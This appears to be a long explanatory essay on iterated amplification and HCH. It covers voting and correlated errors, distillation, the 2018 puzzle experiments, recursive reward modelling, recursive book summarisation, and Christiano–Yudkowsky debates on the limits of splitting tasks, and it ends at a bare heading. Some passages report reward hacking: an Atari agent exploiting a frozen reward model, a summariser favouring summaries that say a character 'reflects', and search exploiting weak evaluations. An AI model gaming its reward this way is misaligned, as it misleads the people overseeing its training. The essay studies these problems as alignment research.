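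Voting on yes-or-no questions lowers accuracy if A is usually wrong. When each attempt is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that the majority of a large group of independent voters is almost certain to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, and almost certain to be wrong if each is right less than half the time. When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread out.

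Independence is a strong assumption for copies of one model. If all three attempts always make the same mistake, H makes thirty calls and H's accuracy is still only 60%. In an intermediate case, half of A's errors are misconceptions, so every copy gives the same wrong answer to 2.5% of subquestions, and the other half are slips that each copy makes independently.

| Method | Each figure right | All ten right | Calls |
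|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 95% | 60% | 10 |
| Majority of three, no shared errors | 99.3% | 93% | 30 |
| Majority of three, half of errors shared | 97.3% | 76% | 30 |
| Majority of three, all errors shared | 95% | 60% | 30 |

If half of the errors are shared across attempts, voting can't raise the chance of getting all ten figures right above 78%, even with unlimited attempts, because it removes only the errors that the attempts don't share.

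*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on a mathematics competition for AI systems, uses a formula for how many independent votes a set of related ones is worth:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of attempts and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth about 2.6 independent votes, and a million are worth only 3.3. According to the paper, giving each copy a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, does not solve this problem, though it is intuitive to expect that the copies would then make different mistakes.

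Using different models may not help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of questions, so someone who could recognise the right answer would have done much better than the vote. That figure probably overstates what the models know, because when there are only a few options, one of fifteen models will sometimes be right by luck.

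Voting raised a model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points, according to a result cited in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025). The model solved each problem several times and gave its most common answer. The paper takes the improvement as evidence that the errors were close to independent. A slip in arithmetic can happen at any step and lead to many different wrong answers, whereas a plausible misreading of a law leads to the same wrong answer each time. In the transit example, voting would probably catch an error in adding up costs, but not a mistaken belief about what tunnels cost.

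H doesn't have to follow the majority. If the copies are checking whether a line in a log file looks suspicious, missing an attack may do far more harm than a false alarm, so H might investigate when only one of five copies flags it. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 language models on four tasks to study how many votes a group should require. Shared errors left some risk of a wrong decision even in large groups, and could also change the number of votes that minimised the expected loss. If H wrongly assumes that five copies are independent, H may set the wrong threshold and trust the result too much.

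### Checking instead of voting

A check by H can catch errors that all copies of A share. Aksu gives a simple rule for how much a check helps, using the odds that an answer is right, which are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

odds after the check = odds before × β/α

β is the proportion of right answers that H accepts, and α is the proportion of wrong answers that H accepts.

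A figure that is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1 of being right. Suppose H accepts 90% of right figures but also 30% of wrong ones. The odds for an accepted figure then triple to 57 to 1, and the chance that ten accepted figures are all right is 84%. This fairly careless check helps more than a majority of three when half of the errors are shared. If H accepted only 10% of wrong figures, the chance that all ten are right would be 94%. H would have to replace the rejected figures, about one in eight with the careless check, and the time spent on this counts as checking time.

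The rule assumes that A's wrong answers are no more convincing to H than any other wrong answers. This is doubtful in the original proposal, where A is similar to H and so shares H's blind spots. If both tend to underestimate the cost of tunnels, H will accept A's low estimate as readily as a correct one, so α equals β and the check has no effect.

H can avoid some of this by testing subanswers against facts instead of judging how plausible they look. In the 2018 shortest-path task, the program that stood in for H got two suggestions for the next point on a route and checked whether a direct link led to each. If only one had a direct link, the program chose it. In all the tasks, when subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive, the program could return a question mark instead of an answer, so that whoever had asked would know not to rely on the result.

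### The comparison with organisations

Christiano and colleagues assumed that H could coordinate copies of A to outperform a single copy. They had no experiments with people to support this and relied on an analogy with human organisations, which often do much better than individuals. They gave three reasons why copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people: any improvement over a single copy is enough, the copies can work one after another, and H doesn't have to manage incentives, politics or conflicting preferences, because each copy is trained only to solve the problem it receives.

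The company analogy supports the comparison with A better than the comparison with H. A company of a hundred people usually achieves more than one employee, but it also works a hundred times as many hours, just as A⁺ uses far more time than A. A manager with a few fast assistants is a better analogy for whether the pair can outperform H in the same amount of time. The manager can easily spend longer explaining a task than it would have taken to do it.

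People in an organisation also share context that the copies of A lack. An engineer estimating the cost of a station might discover that shorter platforms would save a lot of money, and ask the colleague forecasting passenger numbers whether shorter trains would be enough. Both know the project well enough to see why the question matters. A copy of A that receives only the subquestion about the station's cost doesn't know that anyone is forecasting passenger numbers. It can mention the platforms in its answer, but H then has to notice the remark and ask the right follow-up question.

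People who share a goal still have to find out what their colleagues know and which tasks depend on each other, and much of the work in a large organisation consists of this. Removing conflicting interests makes collaboration easier, but it doesn't give people the facts they need. The model's low cost helps more with this, because H can ask many copies to look for connections between the parts, although H still has limited time to read what they find.

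Organisations also benefit from years of learning. Their members arrive with training, spend months learning how a project works, and remember what went wrong last time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, raised a version of this objection in a discussion published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He asked Christiano to consider copies of an agent that is smart but hasn't learned much mathematics, with each copy running for at most one day in total. A modern language model has learned a lot of mathematics before H asks it anything, so the objection is now weaker for knowledge that is already in books. It still applies to anything a worker would have to learn on the job, because each new copy of A starts its subquestion without the experience of earlier copies.

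Christiano identified a similar problem in 2016. He thought the most interesting obstacle for groups of people working in short sittings was a concept slightly too complicated for any one of them to understand in the time available. He noted that the usual approaches to collaboration mostly don't address this. An organisation that needs such a concept can have someone spend a year learning it, but the pair has to divide it into parts that H and each copy of A can understand separately, and then use it correctly even though none of them understands the whole.

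## How does the pair train a stronger model?

A⁺ takes too much time and labor to answer everyday questions. At 15 minutes per sitting, H could answer 32 questions in an eight-hour day, and the ten-level tree described earlier needs 88,573 workers for a single answer.

The proposal avoids this by training A on the answers A⁺ produces. H and A answer many questions together, and A then trains on the questions and final answers, without the subquestions in between. If this training, called distillation, works, A can give in a second an answer that took A⁺ a whole sitting. H then has a better assistant, so the next A⁺ is better too, and A can learn from that one. Iterated amplification repeats the two steps of answering questions together and distilling the answers into A.

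### What each round adds

Suppose that H always asks three subquestions and that A copies A⁺ perfectly. In the first round A knows nothing, so it learns to imitate H working alone. In the second round H consults three copies of this A, and the final answer contains the work of four people. In the third round each of the three copies can do the work of four, which makes 13 with H. After n rounds, A does the work of

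(3ⁿ − 1) / 2

people. After 11 rounds this comes to 88,573, the number in the ten-level tree, but nobody had to run that tree. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.

In practice, copying loses something. If amplification raises accuracy by 10 points and distillation lowers it by 12, the round has made A worse.

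The gains can also run out. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) analyses a loop of similar shape with no human in it, where a model revises its own answers and then trains to give the revised answer first. In the idealised case, the model's first attempt after n rounds matches the original model's attempt number n + 1, so nine rounds of training save nine revisions. The analysis also uses the share of wrong answers that a revision fixes, f, and the share of right answers that it breaks, b. If both stay constant, accuracy approaches

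f / (f + b)

and the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − f − b each round.

In the earlier example, where the subanswers correct 15 of a model's 40 mistakes and spoil 5 of its 60 right answers, the first round raises its accuracy from 60% to 70%. At the same rates, the second round raises it to 75% and the third to 78%, but accuracy never gets above 82%. The hope for amplification is that these rates improve with each round, because a better A gives better subanswers, which should fix more mistakes and spoil fewer right answers for as long as H can find useful ways to split the questions.

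Distillation discards the tree, and A doesn't have to reproduce it internally. Christiano and colleagues expect that A may learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole, which would be more efficient than solving it in pieces. But A's answer no longer comes with a transcript. If the distilled A underestimates the cost of a tram line, H sees only a number and has to split the question again to find out what went wrong. A close match on the training questions also doesn't guarantee that A has the same aims as the people it imitates.

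### The 2018 algorithm

Christiano and colleagues didn't alternate between separate rounds of amplification and distillation. Their system ran four processes at the same time:

1. H answers questions with A's help. The system draws the questions at random and records every subquestion and final answer that H gives.
2. A second model, H′, learns to predict H's choices: what H will ask next, and what H will finally answer.
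3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with A's help. The system keeps each question with its final answer.
4. A trains on these pairs and learns to answer the questions directly.

H′ is meant to save human time, since training A takes far more examples than a person could produce. Its task is easier than A's because it only has to learn how H splits questions and combines answers. In the transit example, H′ would have to predict that H will ask about construction costs, while A would have to estimate them. H′ also copies H's omissions. If H never asks about replacing the vehicles after 15 years, H′ will leave that cost out of every example it generates for A.

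H has to keep working throughout training because the way H combines subanswers depends on what A says, and A keeps changing. An H′ that had only seen H respond to A's early mistakes might respond badly to A's later, better answers. A's training target also changes, because every improvement in A improves the answers it is learning to imitate. To keep the process stable, Christiano and colleagues had H′ consult an average of A's recent versions instead of the latest one.

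When OpenAI announced the method, it described training in stages. People demonstrate very small tasks, A learns them, and people then use A to do slightly larger ones. In the four-process version, these stages arise without anyone scheduling them, because A can't learn to answer a hard question until A⁺ can answer it, and A⁺ can't answer it until A can answer the subquestions.

The training questions also have to include every kind of subquestion that might come up. If A trained only on comparing two transit designs, it would get no practice at estimating what a station costs, and it would give H poor subanswers. Christiano and colleagues could start with a suitable range of questions for their puzzles, but they expected that the designer would have to build one for realistic tasks.

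### What happened on the puzzles

Take the puzzle about repeated shuffles. Write σ for a single shuffle, and σᵏ(x) for the place where the item in position x ends up after k of them. Suppose that a shuffle of eight items moves position 1 to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 5 and 5 to 1, and swaps positions 4 and 7. Where does the item in position 1 end up after five shuffles? The hand-written program that replaced H would split the question like this:

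σ⁵(x) = σ(σ²(σ²(x)))

The program queries A for where position 1 leads after two shuffles, and A returns 6. It then queries A for where position 6 leads after two shuffles, and A returns 8. For the last shuffle, the program looks up position 8 directly and gets the final answer, 5. The program handles any other number of shuffles the same way. It halves the number, queries A for each half, and looks up one more shuffle if the number was odd.

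Questions about two or three shuffles require only lookups, so the program can answer them while A is still guessing. Once A has learned those answers, the program can use A to answer questions about four to seven shuffles, then eight to 15, 16 to 31, and 32 to 63. Following every split for 63 shuffles would take 63 lookups. With a trained A, the program needs only two subanswers from A and one lookup, and A learns to answer the whole question in a single step.

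The other puzzles had different splits but the same kind of training.

| Puzzle | What A has to answer | Calls to the program that replaced H |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables? | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k shuffles? | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of the values of all inputs that match a pattern? | 10,000 |
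| Union find | What label does the group containing this point have? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point in a network to another? | 24,000 |

Each puzzle started at size 8, such as a row of eight items, and gradually grew to size 64, increasing whenever A could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data. Christiano and colleagues compared this method with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model trains on correct answers, and used the same gradual increase in size for both.

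Iterated amplification solved all five puzzles almost as quickly as supervised learning. The aim was to match supervised learning with less information. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program and no correct answers to the questions themselves. At one minute each, a person would need 400 hours to handle 24,000 calls, and more than 80 years of full-time work to label ten million examples.

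Amplification saves human effort but uses more computation. It took somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, because the system had to generate each answer before A could learn from it. Generating an answer took several calls to both A and H′, and A then trained on it about ten times, so generation and training used roughly the same amount of computation.

The experiments don't show whether people can split real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways people would do it. The program split every puzzle by fixed rules, so H′ could easily imitate it. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to require many more examples, and perhaps a high-quality language model as H′. But they thought learning to split tasks would still take much less training than learning to answer them, because splitting a task with A's help is strictly easier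 than solving it without A. That is true for H, but H′ has to predict how H will split the task, which may be hard. Guessing which ten subquestions someone will ask about a transit system could be harder than guessing which design they will choose.

Language models have since made it easier to learn how to split a task, at least from another model's examples. Zhang and colleagues had a large model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through 750 tasks on long texts by writing programs and calling copies of itself. They collected 2,250 transcripts, filtered them, and trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B to imitate the ones they kept. The large model gave final answers incorrectly in 16% of its turns, but the small model still improved substantially after the equivalent of 48 hours of training on one high-end chip. The small model corresponds to H′ more than to a distilled A, because it learned how to split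 up a text and still has to make the calls each time. The transcripts came from a model, so the result doesn't show whether a model could learn as easily from people.

### Learning without a winner

The closest precedent for the loop is AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing forerunner of AlphaZero. Christiano compares the loop to it in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (October 2017). AlphaGo Zero learns to predict which move it will eventually choose and who will win. To choose a move, it uses both predictions to guide 1,600 steps of search through possible continuations. Training on the result of the search improves the first prediction, so the next search starts from a better prediction. The search corresponds to A⁺, and the quick first prediction to A.

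In Go, however, somebody wins even if both players move at random, so a program with a mistaken idea of good play will lose games and get a signal to correct it. Suppose instead that H and A both underestimate the cost of tunnels. A⁺ gives an answer that is too low, A learns it, and H sees the same figure in the next round's subanswers. Nothing in the loop corrects the mistake, and their agreement may make H and A more confident in it.

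A commenter on the post raised this difference, and a reply, apparently from Christiano, agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable. Another commenter suggested that amplification also has a foundation, because H answers the questions at the bottom of the tree without help. This is true, but it protects the loop from errors only if H answers the simplest questions correctly and combines the answers well.

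According to the reply, the concern about stability partly motivated the experiments. The results were reassuring, since A learned the puzzles even though its target kept changing and nobody scored its answers. But the basic facts and the program were correct, so the experiments didn't test what happens when H is wrong.

### Judging instead of answering

A can imitate only answers that A⁺ can produce. H might recognise an excellent transit design without being able to come up with it, even with A's help. A⁺ could therefore score A's work instead of providing an answer to imitate, and A could learn by trial and error to get higher scores. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would use this version.

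Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind developed a version called recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In ordinary reward modelling, a person judges some of a model's work, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict these judgements, and the first model trains to get a high predicted score. The reward model saves human time in much the same way as H′. The recursive version first trains assistants this way on simple tasks. A person then uses the assistants to judge a more capable model on a harder task, and that model can become an assistant in the next round.

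In one example, the task is to write a fantasy novel. Judging the result would normally mean reading the whole book. Instead, assistants summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop, and assess the flow of the prose. These tasks are all easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them. The person then uses the assistants' reports to score the novel.

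The method depends on the assumption that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues support this with a comparison to computational complexity. Finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once and returns to the start can take an enormous amount of time, but checking a proposed route is quick. In logical notation, a person who judges a proposal alone is checking a claim of the form

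∃x φ(x)

which means that there is some proposal x that passes the test φ. With one assistant, the claim becomes

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

which means that there is a proposal x that passes whatever response y the assistant comes up with, such as an objection. Every further level of assistance adds another ∃ or ∀, so the method could in principle cover much harder problems. The analogy assumes that the assistant finds the best response available. A real assistant might miss the one objection that matters.

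Yes-or-no questions are an exception to the assumption, because judging whether "yes" is correct is as hard as answering the question. Leike and colleagues suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to evaluate than to write. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) deals with a related problem in reward models that critique two answers before choosing the better one. With only two options, such a model can easily make the right choice for a bad reason, and training on the choice alone reinforces that reason. The paper's method also rewards critiques that resemble human ones, and trains another model to predict this reward for examples that have no human critique. The method therefore needs fewer human critiques, but it doesn't help people criticise work they can't follow.

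Using a reward brings back the problem of proxies, because a model trained for reward will learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates. Leike and colleagues reproduce an example from Atari games in which researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's predicted score kept rising while its real score collapsed. Leike and colleagues say this problem may be the greatest weakness of reward modelling, and they recommend collecting human feedback throughout training so that people can correct loopholes as they appear.

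Omissions also do more damage when the model is trained for reward. If nobody checks how a transit design serves people who work at night, a model trained to imitate A⁺ will ignore them, as A⁺ did, but a model trained for reward may cut their service, because the savings can improve the parts of the design that affect its score. Leike and colleagues suggest having one assistant list the aspects to judge and another look for missing ones. They leave open whether the assistants' small errors would grow from round to round, or whether the training could be set up to correct them.

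### Summaries of whole novels

In the best-known early test with human judges, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to summarise entire novels. Christiano and Jan Leike, who had by then joined OpenAI, managed the team. They chose the task because it takes people a long time to judge. Reading one of the test books took over 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took more than another hour.

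A simple program cut each book into passages, about 200 on average, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. Three such rounds usually produced a summary of the whole book. At every level, the model could also see its summaries of earlier parts.

People trained the model one step at a time. They wrote some summaries for it to imitate and compared pairs of summaries it had written. A reward model learned from these comparisons to predict which summary they would prefer. To judge a summary of several chapters, people read the model's shorter summaries of the parts instead of the chapters. One such task took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a book.

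For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which were in the model's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5, scores that human summaries also sometimes received. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones.

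The study also supports the idea that judging work takes less time than producing it. With a smaller version of GPT-3 and short passages, 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons gave better results than 20,000 written summaries, although each comparison took about a third as long as writing a summary. But the reward had side effects. At one point the model developed a strong bias toward summaries that began by saying that a character "reflects".

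Many of the summaries read like lists of events. One model only imitated written summaries, and its best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* had two sentences about a woman called Laura who had breast cancer but nothing about the 2008 election. Each step in producing such a summary can be reasonable, because a detail that matters in one passage may not matter in the book as a whole.

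Other mistakes came from missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. The people judging the next level up would probably not have caught this error, because their instructions were to compare each summary with the summaries below it, not with the book. Wu and colleagues suggest that letting people consult the original text might have reduced the build-up of errors.

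Training on the higher levels was disappointing. A model trained only on the first part of each book's tree did about as well as one trained on the whole tree, and the last and most heavily trained of the large whole-tree models was noticeably worse than its predecessor. Wu and colleagues couldn't explain the decline and didn't rule out a bug. They did find that people agreed less often about which summary was better when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. This is a serious problem for the proposal, which relies on human judgement to train the model, because here a weak model made that judgement less reliable. The effect can also be helpful, as more training on single passages generally led to better summaries one level up.

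The study tested only part of the loop. A fixed program did all the splitting, so the results show little about how well people choose subquestions. The study also didn't distill the whole tree into a single model, which would have had to read an entire book at once. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. Many current models can read a whole novel at once and no longer need a tree to summarise it, but a person checking the summary against the book still has to read for 12 hours.

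## Are there problems that repeated splitting cannot solve?

If distillation loses nothing, each round of training adds a level to the tree of people whose combined work A reproduces. Some problems might be unsolvable even with an infinitely deep tree, and more rounds of the same training wouldn't help with those.

### A tree with no last level

Christiano, in *Humans consulting HCH*, a post from January 2016, imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. This is HCH, "humans consulting HCH". If H(Q, X) is the answer that H gives to question Q with X available to consult, then

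HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH)

Christiano thought HCH had plenty of problems, but it was the best way he knew to define "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely. By this definition, a person's enlightened judgment about a transit system is whatever that person would conclude with unlimited help from copies of themselves.

Repeated amplification builds the same tree one level at a time, starting from the empty policy ∅:

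A₁(Q) = H(Q, ∅)

A₂(Q) = H(Q, A₁)

A₃(Q) = H(Q, A₂)

For many questions, the answer soon stops changing as levels are added. To multiply 351 by 5019, workers need only enough levels to get down to single digits, and any further levels give the same product. But if H always contradicted the subanswer, A₁ might be "yes", A₂ "no" and A₃ "yes", and the sequence would never settle. Christiano argues that, under some simple technical assumptions, the sequence settles on a limit, Ω, which is very similar to HCH.

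No computer can calculate Ω, though its description is short, consisting only of H and the rules by which copies of H consult one another. A comment on Christiano's HCH post adds that a trained version can only approximate the limit, because each level needs its own training process and there are infinitely many levels.

In the original version, often called weak HCH, a copy disappears once it has answered. Strong HCH lets the person who asked ask the same copy more questions, and lets copies send each other pointers to other copies. In an example from Ought, a worker asks for the size of an American football field and then asks the same assistant, "What about a soccer field?" A new copy wouldn't know the question was about size. Since nobody can save a real person's state of mind, Ought would give the follow-up question to a new worker along with a record of the earlier exchange.

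Strong HCH is more powerful because an assistant can build up knowledge over many exchanges. It also makes splitting less necessary. If the assistant is more capable than H, H might do best to keep consulting the assistant until it finishes the whole task.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

The factored cognition hypothesis is that people can do any task by splitting it into smaller and smaller tasks until one person can do each of them. Applied to HCH, the hypothesis is that HCH answers every question correctly. This makes sense only for questions that thinking can answer, since no amount of thinking will reveal how a coin landed in a locked room.

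One argument for the hypothesis is that a chain of workers who pass notes can imitate one person who thinks for months. A group of such chains can imitate a team, and a tree of teams can imitate a company or a whole economy. Work that looks indivisible may also have parts. For example, someone stuck on a mathematical problem can list possible approaches by asking which features it shares with problems they have already solved, then try each approach. But this all assumes that workers can put what the next worker needs to know into notes, which is much of what critics dispute.

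Another argument tries to show that time can make up for a lack of ability. Suppose that a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years. Suppose also that someone 20 points lower needs 100 years to match one year of the abler person's work. A person with an IQ of 120 is three such steps down and would need

2,000 × 100³ = 2 billion years

An endless tree allows that much time, but the factor of 100 is a guess, and some steps may be impossible however much time is available. The argument is also about one person who remembers everything, not billions of people who each start from scratch.

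### Reachability and obstructions

Christiano's 2016 post on capability amplification offers a way to state the question more precisely. Let 𝒜 be the set of policies that we can run efficiently, such as everything that a ten-layer neural network could do. A ⪰ C means that A is at least as good as C in every situation. C is reachable from A if

A⁺ ⪰ C

or if 𝒜 contains an intermediate policy B that is reachable from A and from which C is reachable. In other words, a chain of policies leads from A to C, and amplifying each policy gives something at least as good as the next one. The chain needs intermediate policies because A⁺ itself is usually too slow to belong to 𝒜. Training has to replace it with a fast policy, which may be a little worse, before the next amplification.

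The shuffle puzzle from the 2018 experiments has such a chain. The first amplification handles up to three shuffles, and each later one roughly doubles the range, so a policy that handles 63 shuffles is reachable from ∅ in five amplifications. Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from ∅.

An obstruction is a division of 𝒜 into two groups, Low and High, such that amplifying a policy in Low never gives a result as good as any policy in High. A chain that starts in Low therefore stays there, however long it is. If any policy is unreachable from ∅, putting every reachable policy in Low and all the others in High gives an obstruction. Christiano wanted researchers to look for better amplification procedures and for obstructions at the same time, until they had a procedure that reached many policies and an obstruction that showed it could reach no more.

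A policy can be reachable even though nobody knows how to find the chain that leads to it. If amplifying a worse policy can give a better result than amplifying a better one, as Chris_Leong objected, the best successor to A⁺ may not be its closest copy, and could even look worse than A⁺. Hoagy added that the number of policies no better than A⁺ is exponentially large and that there is no clear way to pick out the promising ones. Training that always aims for the closest copy could therefore get stuck below a level reachable in principle.

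The commenter rmoehn thought the definition of an obstruction was circular, because we need to know which policies are better to divide them into Low and High, but amplification was supposed to help define good behaviour. Christiano acknowledges a related difficulty in his post, saying that if someone found a convincing obstruction, he would next ask whether we can sensibly define good behaviour for the policies in High at all.

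### A function stored in one person's head

Christiano gives an example in which an obstruction certainly exists. Suppose H's brain stores a function f that assigns a random 0 or 1 to every string of zeros and ones. You read H a string at one digit per second, and H then tells you its value. Asking H is the only way to find the value.

If a sitting lasts N seconds, H can hear at most N digits. Low consists of the policies that require f only for strings of up to N digits. Amplifying a policy in Low combines it with H's own work during the sitting. Neither involves f for a longer string, so the result is still in Low. A policy that requires f for a string of N + 1 digits is in High, so no number of amplification rounds starting from Low will produce it.

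If N = 3, H and the copies can find f for all 14 strings of one to three digits. To find f(1011), H might split the string and ask for f(10) and f(11). But the values of f are random, so H learns nothing about f(1011) from these two.

The same split, of 1011 into 10 and 11, would work for a function with more structure. Let g be 1 if a string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Then g(10) = 1 and g(11) = 0. Exactly one half has an odd number of ones, so the whole string does too, and g(1011) = 1. Workers who have only three seconds at a time could find g for a string of any length, as long as they could use pointers to pass on parts of it unread.

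H could find f(1011) with one more second. It is unreachable because each sitting has a time limit, and if the limit were raised, the same problem would arise for longer strings.

Some skills may behave like a random function, although nobody's brain stores one. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Christiano credits forum contributor Wei Dai with a version of this argument. People may be able to use a skill only on the kind of input they learned it from. For example, an experienced doctor might recognise an illness on seeing a patient but not from separate reports of the patient's pulse, skin colour and way of walking. If each copy of the doctor gets only one report, none of them can use the skill.

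How much this matters depends on what f contains. Christiano considers the loss of random bits unimportant, since other random bits would be just as good. He thinks losing details of H's values is tolerable, because a system without them could still understand that people want to avoid terrible outcomes, stay in control, and keep their AI from falling behind its competitors. It could learn the details later. He is more concerned about losing information on how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a policy without it could lose out to one that had it.

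In reply to Wei Dai's argument, he says that amplification should produce a policy that learns well from whatever data it receives, and was never meant to preserve everything H has learned about the world. The doctor's skill can be lost, provided that the system can learn to diagnose the illness again from patients' records. The question then becomes whether H could eventually work out how to do the task without ever having trained for it.

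### A textbook that none of its authors understands

Christiano also describes a task that requires a concept too large to learn in one sitting. Copies of H have to write a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Each copy lasts one day and has never encountered calculus. There may be nothing you could show H that would make H understand the theory within a day, so the natural approach of having at least one copy learn it may not work. The understanding would then have to be spread across many copies, who must still write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano says this "sounds like a hard problem".

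Some parts of the task can be split. Workers could check a derivation line by line, because each line follows from earlier ones by a rule that a person can apply without knowing what the symbols mean. Judging an explanation is harder. Suppose a draft compares gravity to a ball rolling on a stretched rubber sheet. A physicist would know this picture leaves out the curvature of time, which is the main reason an apple falls. A worker who doesn't know the theory would have to ask another copy whether the comparison is misleading, and that copy wouldn't know either.

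The textbook case suggests a test for amplification, which is whether copies of H could be organised to write the textbook together. Any amplification procedure that reached a policy capable of writing it would also provide a way to organise them, so if no such way exists, no procedure will work. One team's failure is much weaker evidence, since another team might split the work better.

Christiano suggested studying a related problem in which people quickly evaluate arguments made by experts. This looks easier than writing a textbook from scratch, but he suspected the difference was superficial. Once workers can tell good arguments from bad ones, they can produce good ones together much more easily.

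Much depends on how long each sitting lasts. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post found it plausible that large teams of scientists who each thought for a week could match any human intellectual progress. The same commenter doubted that ten million scientists who each thought for ten minutes could match one scientist's week, although ten million such sittings add up to 190 years. A new worker might need a day or two to absorb what others have discovered, which would leave most of a week for new work. If catching up takes time r and a sitting lasts T, each worker can contribute

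T − r

Once r is longer than T, extra workers add nothing. Another commenter could imagine scientific problems on which a worker given a week would spend all of it catching up.

A reply in the thread, apparently from Christiano, suggests splitting the knowledge as well as the work, so that no worker has to absorb all of it. Suppose a theory describes reality as the only thing that satisfies conditions A and B. One worker can handle A and another B, while others use the theory without knowing the details of either. In the textbook case, one group might handle what relativity implies about clocks and another what it implies about orbits. Someone would still have to notice when a sentence about clocks contradicted one about orbits, so the method depends on how often such connections arise and whether the workers know to look for them.

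### Inventing a method without knowing calculus

Yudkowsky asks how a system of one-day agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. Each agent starts with arithmetic and can understand algebra by the end of the day.

Training reduces a network's error by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The gradient shows which small adjustment reduces the error fastest, and the Hessian shows how the gradient itself changes as the weights change. The Hessian is a table with a row and a column for every weight, so a network with a million weights has a table with a trillion entries. Hessian-free methods avoid writing out the table. They calculate only its effect in one direction, v, for instance by comparing the gradient at two nearby points:

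∇²L(w) v ≈ [∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w)] / ε

Here L is the error, w stands for the weights, ε is a small number, ∇L is the gradient and ∇²L is the Hessian.

Yudkowsky chose this example because it has no obvious everyday metaphor. Acceleration gives people some idea of a second derivative, but he knew of no comparison that would explain Hessian-free optimisation well enough for someone without calculus to use it in an engineering design. He thought that even if one existed, someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

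Yudkowsky also doubted that repetition could create ability that was missing at the start. Suppose a Go-playing network chooses somewhat better moves when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. A second network could learn to jump straight to the state that the original reaches after 100 steps. That would save time without raising the limit, because the networks get no outside information about which moves win. He concluded that amplification works only if the people being amplified could become very capable by thinking indefinitely. He was less worried about a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, but the proposal needs short sittings, because nobody could collect enough training examples if each took a month. He was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day each would ever invent fire or the wheel.

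Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he thought that people, even if each has only a short time, will eventually converge on good enough answers. If he is right, the limit in the Go example doesn't matter much. But his claim about people with only a short time is close to the factored cognition hypothesis itself, so it doesn't give a sceptic a new reason to accept the hypothesis.

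Christiano proposed to settle the specific challenge by experiment. He ruled out using Hessian-free optimisation itself, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He expected to manage tasks that seemed even harder to him, and wanted to know more precisely what Yudkowsky thought would fail.

Another reply in the comments, apparently also from Christiano, addresses calculus by arguing that workers can divide up anything people can write formally, because they can divide up the formal statements. Intuition is then a faster way to reach the conclusions that formal reasoning would reach slowly, and amplification is well suited to replacing speed with many small steps. This is a good answer for workers who already have the rules of calculus and need to apply them, but it is less convincing for Yudkowsky's agents, who have to invent the formal language before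 anyone can divide statements written in it.

The same thread discusses flashes of insight. Workers could replace insight with a search, by proposing a huge number of ideas and evaluating each one. But a powerful search may also find an idea that exploits a weakness in the evaluation. The workers would then need an evaluation process that is hard to fool and can also be divided.

The thread also contains a forecast, apparently by Christiano. He saw a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to split tasks of this kind into tiny pieces, and he expected good demonstrations within one or two years. When a reader asked two years later whether they had appeared, he reported reasonable progress on physics questions, which he considered easier than designing Hessian-free optimisation, but said it was "much slower than I had hoped".

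### Why being able to run any program is not enough

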